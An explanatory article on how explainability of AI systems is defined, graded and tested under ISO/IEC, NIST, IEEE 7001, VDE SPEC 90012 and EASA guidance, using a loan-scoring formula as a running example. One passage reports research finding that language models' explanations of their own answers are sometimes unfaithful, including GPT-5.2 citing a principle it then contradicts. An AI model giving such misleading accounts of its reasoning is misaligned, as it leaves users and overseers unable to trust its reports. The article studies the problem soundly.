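# Explainability Levels for AI Systems and How Explanations Are Tested

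## What an AI explanation is and how it can be wrong

An AI system is explainable to a given audience if that audience can understand the reasons for its behaviour. Demand for explainability grew with machine learning, in which a program adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit past examples. Nobody writes down the rules the model follows, and a large model may have billions of parameters, so even its developers may be unable to tell why it refused a loan or marked a scan as suspicious. Banks, courts and hospitals still use these models. Regulators and standards bodies have therefore asked for explanations, and some have drawn up scales of how much explanation a system must provide, and to whom.

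A scale like this grades what an explanation contains but not whether it accurately describes what the system computed, which is usually harder to check.

### Explainability, transparency and interpretability

The definition of explainability above follows ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025), a technical specification from the two international organisations that write joint standards for information technology. The phrase "given audience" matters because a developer hunting for a fault can use an account of a model's inner workings that would mean nothing to a loan applicant. The same document defines transparency as the property that appropriate information about a system, such as its design choices, data sources and known limitations, reaches the people concerned. A lender could publish all of this information without explaining to an applicant why the model turned down their particular application.

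Standards bodies disagree on whether interpretability differs from explainability. ISO/IEC remark that some circles use "interpretability" for what TS 6254 calls explainability, and they decline to separate the two. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) separates them in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of its AI Risk Management Framework. There, transparency concerns "what happened" in a system, explainability concerns "how" it reached a decision, and interpretability concerns "why". However, a note to an earlier ISO/IEC definition assigns the question "Why?" to explainability. That definition appears in *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working page of ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, the committee for AI standards. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023), a review of policy documents from the EU, the US and the UK,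 reported no consensus on either term in the AI standards community.

The two bodies agree more closely on where explainability belongs, which is under trustworthiness. ISO/IEC define trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. The examples that accompany this definition include safety, privacy and transparency but not explainability. However, the main vocabulary standard, ISO/IEC (2022), does include a subclause on AI explainability under the heading "Trustworthiness", next to robustness, controllability and bias. NIST lists "explainable and interpretable" as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, in a framework that it is now revising. Neither placement is a grade of how explainable a system is, and ISO/IEC (2020), an overview of trustworthiness in AI, expressly excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope.

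### A refused loan

A very small model shows what there is to explain. Imagine a lender that scores every applicant with one formula:

score = 3 × income band − 4 × missed payments − 2 × postcode flag

The flag is 1 for applicants from certain districts and 0 for everyone else, and the lender approves any score of 5 or more. An applicant in income band 3, with one missed payment and a flagged postcode, scores 9 − 4 − 2 = 3. The lender refuses. It could explain the refusal at increasing depth:

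1. An automated system made the decision.
2. The missed payment counted against you.
3. Here is the full formula, with the threshold and your own values filled in.
4. Here are the changes that would have brought approval. With no missed payment you would have scored 7, and with no postcode flag you would have scored 5.

The first of these is true but nearly useless. The second gives the applicant something to act on but doesn't show how much it mattered. With the third, the applicant can redo the sum and catch a mistake in the data, such as a payment the bank wrongly recorded as late. The fourth is a counterfactual explanation, which states what change in the input would have changed the output. The applicant could work it out from the third, along with other routes to approval (one income band higher gives 6). But stating it directly makes it clear that somebody with the same income and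 the same missed payment would get the loan if they lived in an unflagged district.

ISO/IEC call an explanation local if it describes how a model arrived at a single prediction, and global if it describes how the model determines its predictions in general. If a lender tells an applicant, "The missed payment counted against you," that explanation is local. The lender's formula is a global explanation because it applies to every application, and the lender can turn it into a local one by filling in one applicant's values.

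### Readable models and post hoc explanations

The lender's formula is an inherently interpretable model, which means people can read and follow its structure. Disclosing a model's structure does not by itself make the model interpretable. ISO/IEC point out that people usually cannot understand a structure of millions of parameters, even with full access to it.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues for using readable models wherever the stakes are high. A main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again after release. COMPAS needs more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that three if-then rules using only age and the number of past crimes predict about as well. Rudin says such results are common when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised features,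 so accuracy often does not require an unreadable model. The argument is weaker for images, where Rudin concedes that deep learning brought major gains and that interpretability is much harder to define.

Developers who do use an unreadable model, a "black box", turn to post hoc explanation: they analyse the model after training. One common method is to fit a second, simpler model to the outputs of the first. LIME, a well-known technique, does this in the neighbourhood of a single case. *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), a review of explanation methods in medicine, gives the rule by which LIME picks its explanation:

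ξ(x) = the g that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, x is the case being explained, and g is a candidate explanation, such as a short linear formula. L measures how far g's predictions differ from f's on cases near x, and πₓ defines what counts as near. Ω is a penalty for g's complexity. LIME therefore balances agreement with the black box against ease of reading. No term in the rule measures how f reaches its predictions.

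Rudin objects that explanations of black-box models must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation matched the model completely, it would be the model, and nobody would need the black box. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

Readable models need testing too. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim until someone has tested it. Their example is attention, a component of language models that assigns weights to the words of a text. Researchers had treated those weights as a built-in explanation of the model's output, but later studies cast doubt on that interpretation.

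### Faithfulness, fidelity and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg mainly want to distinguish two qualities that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. For example, a developer might train a text generator on human-written explanations and attach it to a classifier. The generator will produce fluent, sensible reasons, but nothing in its training ties them to what the classifier did. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case.

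They conclude from this that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in measuring faithfulness, a rule that many evaluations break. People who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it. They also argue that better performance by users does not prove faithfulness, using the example of an imaginary system that highlights words in a text as the supposed reasons for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon do better with the highlights than without them because highlighted punctuation goes with wrong answers, even though none of the highlights show the system's real reasons.

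Fidelity is the degree to which an explanation predicts the model's outputs. When the explanation is itself a small model, such as the one LIME produces, researchers can compute fidelity as an accuracy score that measures how often the two models agree. This makes fidelity much easier to measure than faithfulness, and tempting to use as a substitute. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that this substitution assumes two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process.

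The lender's formula shows how the assumption can fail. Suppose the applicants with short employment in the lender's files are exactly those with flagged postcodes. An analyst who has never seen the formula could write another that replaces the postcode flag with short employment and keeps the same weight of 2. This formula would have perfect fidelity on the applicants on file, because it would give each of them the right score, but it would be wrong about what the lender computes. The error would appear with the first applicant who had short employment and an unflagged postcode, because the two formulas would give that applicant different scores.

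Rudin describes a case where the same error has real consequences. Most models that predict reoffending use age and criminal history and do not explicitly use race. Because both factors correlate with race in the data, a second model that does use race can imitate such a model fairly well, and can produce the explanation that the original model predicts an arrest because the person is black. Rudin thinks this may be the main flaw in the analysis of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica fitted a linear model that depended on race and concluded that COMPAS also depended on race, beyond what age and criminal history accounted for. Rudin argues only that agreement between the two models could not establish which factors COMPAS uses, which falls short of defending COMPAS.

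An explanation can also be unconvincing because it is accurate. *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing medical AI, describes a classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information printed in the background of the image. An explanation that highlights the background looks absurd beside a map of the tumour, so it scores low on plausibility. But it is correct about this classifier, and a hospital needs to know that the classifier relies on the background. Experiments in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also support the distinction between plausibility and fidelity. They used a controlled setting that contained a shortcut, an easy cue unrelated to the real task, and tested several training methods meant to steer models towards the proper evidence. Some of the methods improved the plausibility of explanations more consistently than their fidelity.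 Another could make models more robust when the shortcut changed, while the fidelity of the explanations fell. The paper concludes that fidelity cannot be inferred from plausibility or robustness. It adds that high fidelity would not show that a model relies on the right evidence, only that the explanation better captures what the model does.

Usage is looser than these distinctions suggest. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation methods, observes that researchers often use "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "fidelity" interchangeably. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict how the model will behave on related inputs, which comes close to what others call fidelity. Their test applies to language models, which can write explanations of their own answers. A second model sees a question and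 the first model's answer, and has to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. It makes the prediction once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the gain in accuracy as a share of the gain that was possible:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

A rise from 70% to 79% would therefore score 0.09 ÷ 0.30, or 30%. Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 7,000 pairs of questions, scores ranged from 11% to 37%. The explanations contained information, but some were misleading. Depending on the model, between about 5% and 15% of them led all five predicting models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the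 sexes were reversed, it chose to swerve and kill the men, contrary to the principle it had cited.

That failure is strong evidence against the stated principle, but passing such a test is weaker evidence for an explanation. Mayne and colleagues take their altered questions from real datasets because artificial edits often produce nonsense. But two factors that always occur together in the data will also occur together in the test, so the analyst's short-employment formula would pass.

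### Two bad explanations of the same refusal

Suppose the lender now writes to the refused applicant: "Your income added 9 points and your missed payment took away 4. Without the missed payment, we would have approved the loan." Every statement in the letter is true. The letter is much more detailed than "the missed payment counted against you", since it gives factors, their weights and a counterfactual, but it omits the postcode. Only an applicant who knows the approval threshold could notice that 9 − 4 is 5, which should have been enough.

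The lender may not be hiding the postcode on purpose. ISO/IEC accept that an explanation for an end user can focus on what that user controls, and so "optimize for comprehension (and control) over faithfulness" to the system's inner workings. Most people can pay a bill on time more easily than they can move house, so leaving out the postcode fits that approach. However, the explanation then omits the factor the applicant would have most reason to contest.

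A different letter might read: "You have been in your job for only seven months. This took 6 points off your 9 and left you with 3. After a full year the deduction ends and you would qualify." This explanation is wrong because the formula does not include length of employment. It is still plausible, since lenders do care about steady employment and the arithmetic gives the right score. An applicant who trusts the letter, waits five months and applies again with the same income, missed payment and address will score 3 again.

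*Unifying VXAI* groups both faults, incompleteness and incorrectness, under fidelity on the ground that evaluators cannot meaningfully separate them. But here the formula is visible, so we can easily tell that the letter about the missed payment is incomplete and the letter about employment is incorrect.

Depth and faithfulness are therefore separate scales. The explanation "An automated system made the decision" is entirely faithful but has almost no depth. The letter about employment has more depth because it gives a factor, a weight and a counterfactual, but its reason is invented. A lack of depth can be harder to notice in explanations of image classifiers. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog with two saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter to an output. The maps for the labels "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same. Even if both maps are right about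 which pixels matter, they don't show how the network uses them.

Depth does help in one respect, because a detailed explanation makes more claims that can be tested. The promise of approval after a year, for example, is a prediction that turns out to be false, whereas a remark about the applicant's "overall profile" is too vague to test in this way. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that evaluators should stop seeking perfect faithfulness, since any explanation simpler than its model loses something. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a particular model, task or kind of input, and whether that is enough for the intended use.

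Anyone with the lender's formula can answer that question for the letter about employment in a minute, but nobody has such a formula for a large neural network. Researchers instead use indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, notes that the results of these faithfulness tests can vary between tasks or models.

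## Transparency levels in IEEE 7001

IEEE 7001 is a technical standard that grades the transparency of autonomous systems from 0 to 5. It covers robots and driverless cars as well as software such as chatbots and credit-scoring systems. The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, published it on 4 March 2022. IEEE (2022) describes its contents as "measurable, testable levels of transparency". IEEE gives a rejected loan application as an example of a failure that people may be unable to trace without transparency.

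Alan Winfield, a roboticist, chaired the group that wrote the standard. While it was still a draft, *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) explained how the levels work and why the group chose them. The published standard kept the draft's main features. It has the same five audiences, with five levels for each, according to *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*, an article from IEEE SA, the association's standards arm. It also still defines levels without advising designers how to reach them. Neither of these summaries lists the levels one by one, so the wording below follows a shortened version of the draft that Winfield and colleagues wrote for robots.

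### Definitions and audiences

The working group defined transparency as information that a system or its designers give to a stakeholder. The definition requires this information to be honest, relevant to the causes of an action, decision or behaviour, and understandable to the stakeholder. Winfield and colleagues add that "honest" rules out anything false or deceptive.

The condition about causes makes this definition stricter than the ISO/IEC one, which a lender could meet without explaining any decision. The draft defines explainability as the extent to which non-experts can access a system's internal state and decision-making, so explainability is the part of transparency that serves lay people.

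The five audiences are users, the public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. Each has its own scale. The scales for users and investigators deal most directly with explanations:

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual describing the robot's behaviour in various situations | A device that records the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
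| 2 | The manual as an interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" in text or speech | A log that follows an open or industry standard and includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if...?" | A log that also includes the reasons for those decisions |
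| 5 | Not defined | Tools that help investigators visualise the log |

The investigators' levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 also has everything from the levels below it. An investigator who reads the robot's logged reasons can therefore compare them with the sensor data and commands from the same moment. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a designer can offer a simulation instead of a manual, or a "why" function without either.

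The table doesn't define level 5 for users, although Winfield and colleagues write elsewhere in the paper that every audience has definitions for levels 1 to 5. IEEE SA also counts five levels for users in the published standard.

The working group set level 1 at what a well-designed system of 2021 already offered or could easily add, such as the manual that came with most robots. It deliberately placed some higher levels beyond the technology of the time, including the "why" and "what if" functions, for which researchers had only early methods. Level 4 for investigators was also hard, because a logger can record reasons only if it has access to the internal processes of the robot's control system, which the robot's ordinary software interface would not normally provide.

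A higher level for users can come with a shallower explanation. A lender that printed its full scoring formula in a guide for applicants would be at roughly level 1. It would be at roughly level 3 if its website instead answered "Why?" with "The missed payment counted against you", even though the formula explains far more.

The other scales mostly concern documents and warnings. For the public, level 1 requires a system to identify itself as a machine, and higher levels add information about the data it collects. Certifiers start with documents showing how the designer tested the system. At higher levels they may receive the source code and whatever they need to repeat the tests. If the system learns, this includes details of where its training data came from. Lawyers look for evidence of good management, such as a certified quality system or an ethical risk assessment.

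### How an assessor awards a level

The working group turned each level into a yes-or-no question because transparency is not a physical quantity like energy consumption. An assessor decides whether the property that the level requires is demonstrably present.

Under the draft's rule, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single audience, so a robot whose only transparency measure is a user manual would pass. Winfield and colleagues think this could be adequate for some harmless uses, but they call a bare statement of compliance misleading and want assessors to report the levels for each audience. An ethical risk assessment should determine which levels a system needs, since a fault in a driverless car can do more harm than a fault in a music recommender. The minimum falls well short of the principle IEEE gives for the published standard, that people should always be able to understand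 why and how a system behaved as it did.

Developers and assessors can use the levels to grade an existing system in a System Transparency Assessment. They can also write a System Transparency Specification, before or during design, that sets out the levels a system must reach.

### A teddy bear and a vacuum cleaner

Winfield and colleagues illustrate both procedures with imaginary products. RoboTED is a robot teddy bear with a wireless internet connection, cameras for eyes and a chatbot for conversation. It can recognise faces and crawl. nextVac is a company that makes robot vacuum cleaners for homes and now wants to sell a model to hospitals and care homes. The assessment of RoboTED and the specification for nextVac's cleaner came out as follows:

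| Audience | RoboTED (assessed) | nextVac cleaner (specified) |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2: a manual for parents and an interactive online guide | 1 and 2: a manual and an interactive online guide |
| Public and bystanders | 1: it announces that it is a robot when it wakes | 1 and 2: lights and sounds show what it is doing; markings show where its sensors are |
| Safety certifiers | 2: a toy-safety certificate and descriptions of the system and its validation | 3: similar documents and a simulation of the robot |
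| Accident investigators | 2: a data log | 3: a data log that includes high-level decisions |
| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2: an ethical risk assessment | 4: quality certification, risk assessment, ethical governance and complete audit trails |

Winfield and colleagues graded RoboTED's transparency to investigators as if the toy had an event recorder, similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. An earlier ethical risk assessment had recommended adding one after finding that the toy kept no log of events, which would have made an accident almost impossible to investigate.

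The nextVac specification also gives reasons for leaving some levels out. The cleaner has only a few behaviours and does not learn, so its designers see no need for it to answer questions or log its reasons. However, the specification's entry of Level 3 for investigators looks optimistic, because that level requires the log to follow an existing standard. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that no such standard yet existed for robots in general, and the specification does not name one.

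Neither product has a "why" function, so the examples do not show how an assessor would judge one.

### Whether the answer has to be true

The IEEE 7001 assessment procedure, as Winfield and colleagues describe it, has no step that compares a system's explanation with what the system computed. For example, if a child asked the toy RoboTED why it had crawled away, its chatbot might well produce an answer, even if the chatbot had no access to the program that moves the legs. Winfield and colleagues do not credit RoboTED with level 3. But if its manufacturer presented the chatbot as a "why" function, the toy would meet the requirement to explain its previous action to the user on request.

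The lender could pass in the same way. In its letter, it clearly explains the decision, with numbers, by citing the applicant's short time in the job. The formula does not include employment, but an assessor who checked only that applicants receive an explanation would not discover that.

The standard's best defence on this point is its honesty condition. The working group defined transparency as honest information about causes, so a system that gives a false explanation should not earn the level, whether the falsehood is a lie or a mistake. The letter about employment would clearly fail. The other letter, which gave the missed payment as the reason and omitted the postcode, contains only true statements, so an assessor would have to decide whether the omission made it deceptive.

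Under this condition, a false explanation breaches the standard, but an assessor can detect the breach only by knowing what the system computed. The paper gives no method for finding that out when the system is a neural network.

The "what if" level is easier to check from outside. If a care robot says it would call for help after a fall by its user, someone can stage a fall and see whether it does. Several such trials would test the fidelity of the robot's answers, but not their faithfulness. The users' levels are not cumulative, so a robot can have a "why" function without offering any "what if" answers to test.

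Investigators are better placed than users to catch a reason that doesn't fit, because at level 4 they receive the logged reasons together with the inputs and decisions. If the robot also had a "why" function, they could compare the explanations it gave the user with the reasons it logged. The draft does not require this comparison, and it treats each audience's level as independent of the others. The logged reasons also need checking. A robot that follows written rules can log which rule applied, but a neural network has no such rules, so its designers would have to add a method of producing reasons, and that method could be wrong.

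*IEEE P7001* reports that the working group disagreed over whether people should receive raw information, such as a log, or an explanation that puts it in context. Some members doubted that explanations were desirable, because a system that interprets its own behaviour can introduce bias or error. The group also asked whether a neural network is transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand what it does.

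Winfield and colleagues also list excessive trust as a difficulty, which makes an unchecked answer more dangerous. They cite a 2020 study by Kaur and others in which explanation tools led people to place too much confidence in a model. RoboTED's risk assessment had already identified excessive trust by children and parents as a hazard, and a fluent "why" function could increase it. An explanation could also reveal private information about the child. The remaining difficulties include how new the field is, the choice between text and pictures, and uncertainty about what each audience would want transparency for.

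The paper also concedes that several higher levels require techniques that were not yet developed enough to apply readily, such as "why" and "what if" answers for lay users. It argues that assessment is still worthwhile, especially if it exposes gaps in systems that learn. This argument works well when a system has no "why" function, because the assessor records the missing level and makes the gap visible. The argument is weaker now that a developer can connect a language model that answers almost any question fluently. The system then appears to meet the level, but its answers may be as misleading as some of the explanations that Mayne and colleagues tested.

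### What VDE SPEC 90012 grades

VDE SPEC 90012 grades explanations in more detail. VDE, Germany's association for electrical, electronic and information technologies, developed it with companies such as Bosch, Siemens and SAP and published it in April 2022. VDE (2022) took its A to G scale from the energy labels on household appliances. The scheme covers transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) breaks each of these values into criteria and each criterion into questions, and describes what earns each grade.

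Transparency has four criteria: documentation of the data, documentation of how the system operates, intelligibility, and access for outsiders. One of the questions under intelligibility asks directly what degree of explainability the product provides:

- **A:** An interface gives details of the decision-making process, and people can understand the system's whole logic.
- **B:** The interface is the same, but people can understand only the reasons for individual decisions.
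- **C:** The interface shows the most relevant features and, roughly, how they interact.
- **D:** Explanations are available, but only experts can use them, after the fact.
- **E:** Experts must first adapt the explanation method to the particular model.
- **F:** People can understand the model only in theory.
- **G:** Nobody knows a way to interpret the model.

This is much closer to a scale of explanation depth than the IEEE levels for users are. The lender's published formula could earn an A, while a list of the most important factors would earn about a C. Another question is whether the developer chose the most intelligible model that could do the job, so an assessor can grade whether the developer followed Rudin's argument for readable models.

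The evidence consists largely of documents, interface features and feedback from people. To earn the top grade for informing users, a developer must design the interface around feedback from users and affected people, for example by testing it with them or drawing on experience with earlier products. A similar question covers explanations for people affected by a decision. These demands are sensible, and the draft's shortened table has no equivalent of IEEE's yes-or-no test for a "why" function. Feedback shows whether people understand an explanation and find it useful, and a panel of loan applicants might rate the letter about employment highly. However, none of the transparency questions covers whether an explanation agrees with the model.

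The questions about access help more. To earn the best grade for system access, an owner must open the system to outsiders such as researchers, watchdogs and courts. The owner may ask them to sign a non-disclosure agreement, but it must not stop them from publishing their conclusions. Another question is who can see the names of the data attributes that the system used, and the best answer is "everyone". If a lender had that grade, its applicants would see that the list included "postcode flag" but not employment, which would give them grounds to challenge both misleading letters. This access lets people check explanations, but a product can earn the grade even if nobody has checked them.

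Averaging weakens the result. Hauschke and Hildebrandt convert the grades into scores from 0 for A to 6 for G, and average them first within each criterion and then across the criteria. Suppose a product gets an F for its degree of explainability and an A for the other three questions about intelligibility. Its average is

(0 + 5 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 1.25

which rounds to 1, a B. If the other three criteria all earn an A, the average for transparency is 0.25, which rounds to 0. The product receives an A for transparency with a model that people can understand only in theory. (If "rounded to the next integer", the scheme's wording, means rounding up, the product receives a B.) Someone choosing a product would need to see the grade for explainability itself.

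Unlike VDE SPEC 90012, a later German scheme sets minimum grades. *MISSION KI*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools, describes this scheme as a voluntary November 2025 quality standard for low-risk AI that draws on the VDE scheme. Companies first decide how critical each requirement is for their product, then grade themselves from A to D. They need an A on any requirement with a high protection need. Companies must document their evidence, and the standard encourages technical tests, but outside validation is optional. VDE offers to work through the assessment with its customers.

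### IEEE 7001 in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still cite IEEE 7001, sometimes describing more than its minimum requires. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025), a comparison of approaches to AI governance, says the standard requires systems to disclose their operational logic and limitations so that users can understand and contest decisions. Under the draft's rule, however, a system could comply with a manual that describes its behaviour but not its logic. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) cites the standard among its references on robots and automated vehicles. Such citations show awareness of the standard but do not establish any product's transparency level.

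Winfield and colleagues proposed judging the success of IEEE 7001 by whether it was applied to real systems and led to more precise standards for fields such as autonomous vehicles and healthcare. IEEE keeps the standard active but lists no current projects for its working group. IEEE also certifies AI systems through its CertifAIEd programme, for which it published separate transparency criteria (IEEE, 2022), so a CertifAIEd certificate is not an IEEE 7001 grade.

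Newer documents have taken other approaches. A 2025 scoresheet is meant to fill gaps in standards of this kind. In August 2026 the German standards institute DIN published *Application-Oriented Transparency Requirements for AI Systems*, which organises requirements around eight guiding questions, including what information to provide, to whom, and at which stage of a system's life.

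## Explanation requirements in European aviation safety guidance

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) starts from the authority an AI system has and works out what pilots or air traffic controllers need to know to work with it, rather than grading how well the system explains itself. Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024) sets out the full scheme, which applies to safety-related uses across aviation, from landing aids to inspecting parts for damage.

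Companies seeking approval from EASA, which it calls applicants, have good reason to follow this concept paper, although it is not law and EASA does not present it as definitive guidance. In *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), a special condition for small aeroplanes, EASA asks applicants to show that they comply with every applicable objective in the paper's first issue. EASA wrote the condition because companies were proposing systems with neural networks, and its existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability. In its AI Roadmap of May 2023, EASA reported that it was already applying its concept papers to certification projects in this way.

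### Explanations for engineers and explanations for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how an application produces its results, with appropriate detail and timing. The ISO/IEC and IEEE definitions do not include timing, but it matters in a cockpit, where an explanation can come too late to use.

EASA separates two kinds of explainability. Development and post-operations explainability serves engineers, certification authorities and accident investigators, who want to examine the system's inner workings in detail to find errors and bias. Operational explainability serves end users such as pilots and controllers, who need information relevant to their task. On this point, EASA cites a 2021 white paper on machine learning in certified systems, in which the certification workgroup of the DEEL research project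 also explored the need for explanations by category of user. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024), in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II*, a joint report by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, call the white paper's findings compatible with those of their own earlier project.

EASA expects engineers, certifiers and investigators to need explanations at every level of AI authority. The demands on the applicant vary mainly with criticality, meaning how much harm a failure could do. The explanations that pilots and controllers need depend on the AI level.

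### Levels 1A to 3B

| AI level | Who decides and acts | EASA's example | Explanation for the end user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | The person, with better information | A display that detects and shows nearby aircraft | Nothing beyond existing rules for interface design |
| 1B | The person, with help in choosing | An assistant that proposes where to divert a flight | Enough to use the output in making a decision |
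| 2A | The system does assigned tasks; the person oversees it and can override it | An assistant that configures the aircraft for landing | Explanations and feedback that let the two cooperate |
| 2B | Both work towards a shared goal and can reassign tasks as they go | A virtual co-pilot for a single pilot | Explanations that let the two negotiate and argue |
| 3A | The system, though a person can override it when needed | Several drones managed by one person on the ground | Enough to know when to override |
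| 3B | The system alone | A fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

Issue 2 sets objectives only for Levels 1 and 2, so its entries for Level 3 are forecasts. EASA also rates how much it expects each level to change the way people and systems interact. The rating is none at 1A, medium at 1B and 2A, high at 2B and very high at 3A.

Explanations become more important as the interaction changes, but not necessarily deeper. A virtual co-pilot must justify its plan against the pilot's alternative, which takes more than a list of factors. Someone managing several drones may need less detail about each one, provided it arrives in time to intervene. At Level 3B, explanations for end users are no longer required, although the system has the most authority. Engineers and investigators still need explanations at that level, and investigators would have no pilot to interview after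 an accident.

An AI level therefore does not measure explainability. A system at level 2B has more authority than one at 1B, but its explanations could easily be worse.

### What engineers and investigators get

EASA sets out 19 explainability objectives, numbered EXP-01 to EXP-19. For many of them it adds an "anticipated means of compliance", which describes how an applicant could meet the objective.

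| Objectives | What the applicant must do |
|---|---|
| EXP-01 to EXP-03 | Identify who besides end users needs explanations, what they need, and which methods will provide them |
| EXP-04 to EXP-08 | Give a confidence level for outputs; monitor inputs, outputs and confidence; record the results |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain the system's behaviour afterwards |
| EXP-10 to EXP-12 | Work out the need to explain each output to end users, and make explanations clear and relevant |
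| EXP-13 and EXP-14 | Set the level of detail, and let users adjust it if the system allows customisation |
| EXP-15 and EXP-16 | Set the timing, and provide more on request |
| EXP-17 | Ensure that explanations are valid |
| EXP-18 and EXP-19 | Train users to handle the monitoring results, and tell them about unsafe operating conditions |

Under EXP-02, explanations for engineers and certifiers should at least strengthen the link between inputs and outputs, help detect remaining bias and help show that there is no unintended behaviour. Under EXP-03, the applicant chooses the method. For global explanations, EASA mentions techniques such as finding the inputs that most strongly activate part of a network. For local ones, it mentions saliency maps, which researchers test by randomising the network or deleting the highlighted pixels. These suggestions come from the report by Cima and colleagues,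 whose main example is a neural network that spots other aircraft. EASA calls the list illustrative because it mostly suits networks that process images. EASA sets no minimum score for a method.

EXP-09 requires recording to start automatically no later than the system does and to continue for as long as the system operates. The data should let an airline detect departures from expected behaviour, and let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs before an accident. They should also show when communication between the system and its user had degraded, which may mean recording voices or images of the workstation. If the system is on board an aircraft, its data must be stored in crashworthy memory.

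These means of compliance do not mention logging the system's reasons, which IEEE's draft required at level 4 for investigators. Recorded inputs and outputs may be more useful to an investigator than logged reasons whose quality is unknown. An investigator with a copy of the model could rerun it on the recorded inputs, change one of them and see whether the output changes.

### A diversion assistant

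EASA gives a diversion assistant as an example of Level 1B. Suppose that fog has closed an airliner's destination and the assistant compares two other airports. It expresses each consideration in minutes, adds them up and proposes the airport with the lower total:

| Airport | Flying time | Wind penalty | Cost of rebooking passengers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eastfield | 30 | 10 | 5 | 45 |
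| Northport | 20 | 5 | 25 | 50 |

The assistant proposes Eastfield because of rebooking costs. On flying time and wind alone, Northport would win by 25 to 40. A real assistant might use a neural network that contains no such table, but the table makes it possible to check what the captain is told.

The captain has to accept or reject the proposal, so this output needs an explanation (EXP-10). The explanation must be clear and unambiguous (EXP-11), and relevant enough for the captain to judge whether the proposal is appropriate (EXP-12). EASA suggests that a relevant explanation might include the system's goal, the assumptions and context behind its training, its usual reasoning and the weight of each factor, the circumstances it considered, and the sources of its data. It also says that strategies for trading off operational needs, cost and risk "could be part of the explanation when needed",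 and this captain most needs to know about that trade-off.

The "level of abstraction" in EXP-13 is the amount of detail in an explanation. EASA wants applicants to set it according to the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the user's trust in the system. A novice may need more detail than an experienced pilot. In an emergency, the explanation should be short because a long one takes time and attention to absorb, but one that is too short may not give the pilot a proper understanding.

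The diversion shows how hard this trade-off can be. If a fire broke out, the captain would want the nearest suitable airport and have no time to read the full table. A brief message such as "Eastfield: open, 30 minutes" would hide that the assistant chose Eastfield to save money, even though another airport was ten minutes closer. The designer could avoid this by putting the deciding factor first at every level of detail, but EXP-13 does not specifically require it.

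A user's trust in a system is a questionable reason to shorten its explanations. EASA observes that users who trust a system may accept less detail, while those with little trust may ask for more. But if explanations get shorter as trust grows, a pilot who trusts a faulty assistant too much would have the least information to catch its mistake. In a later paper, EASA (2026) lists excessive trust among the problems that AI can create.

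EXP-14 applies where a system allows customisation. The designer can set a default level of detail, users can choose their own in advance, or the system can adapt it to the situation within limits the designer sets. The diversion assistant, for example, could give a full comparison in calm cruise and one line during an emergency.

EASA counts training before a flight as "latent explainability", because pilots who have learned how a system works can partly interpret its behaviour for themselves. If the captain had learned in training that the assistant considers rebooking costs, even the one-line message would be enough for the captain to ask whether those costs were a factor.

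For explanations given in flight, the applicant has to decide whether they should come before, during or after a decision (EXP-15). An explanation should come first if the action affects the conduct of the flight. EASA's example is a system that can lower the landing gear, which would change the aircraft's performance and could startle a crew that had no warning. If the crew has no time to read the explanation, it can come afterwards. The diversion assistant has to give at least a short explanation before the captain chooses, and it has to let the captain ask for more (EXP-16).

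### Whether the explanation is valid

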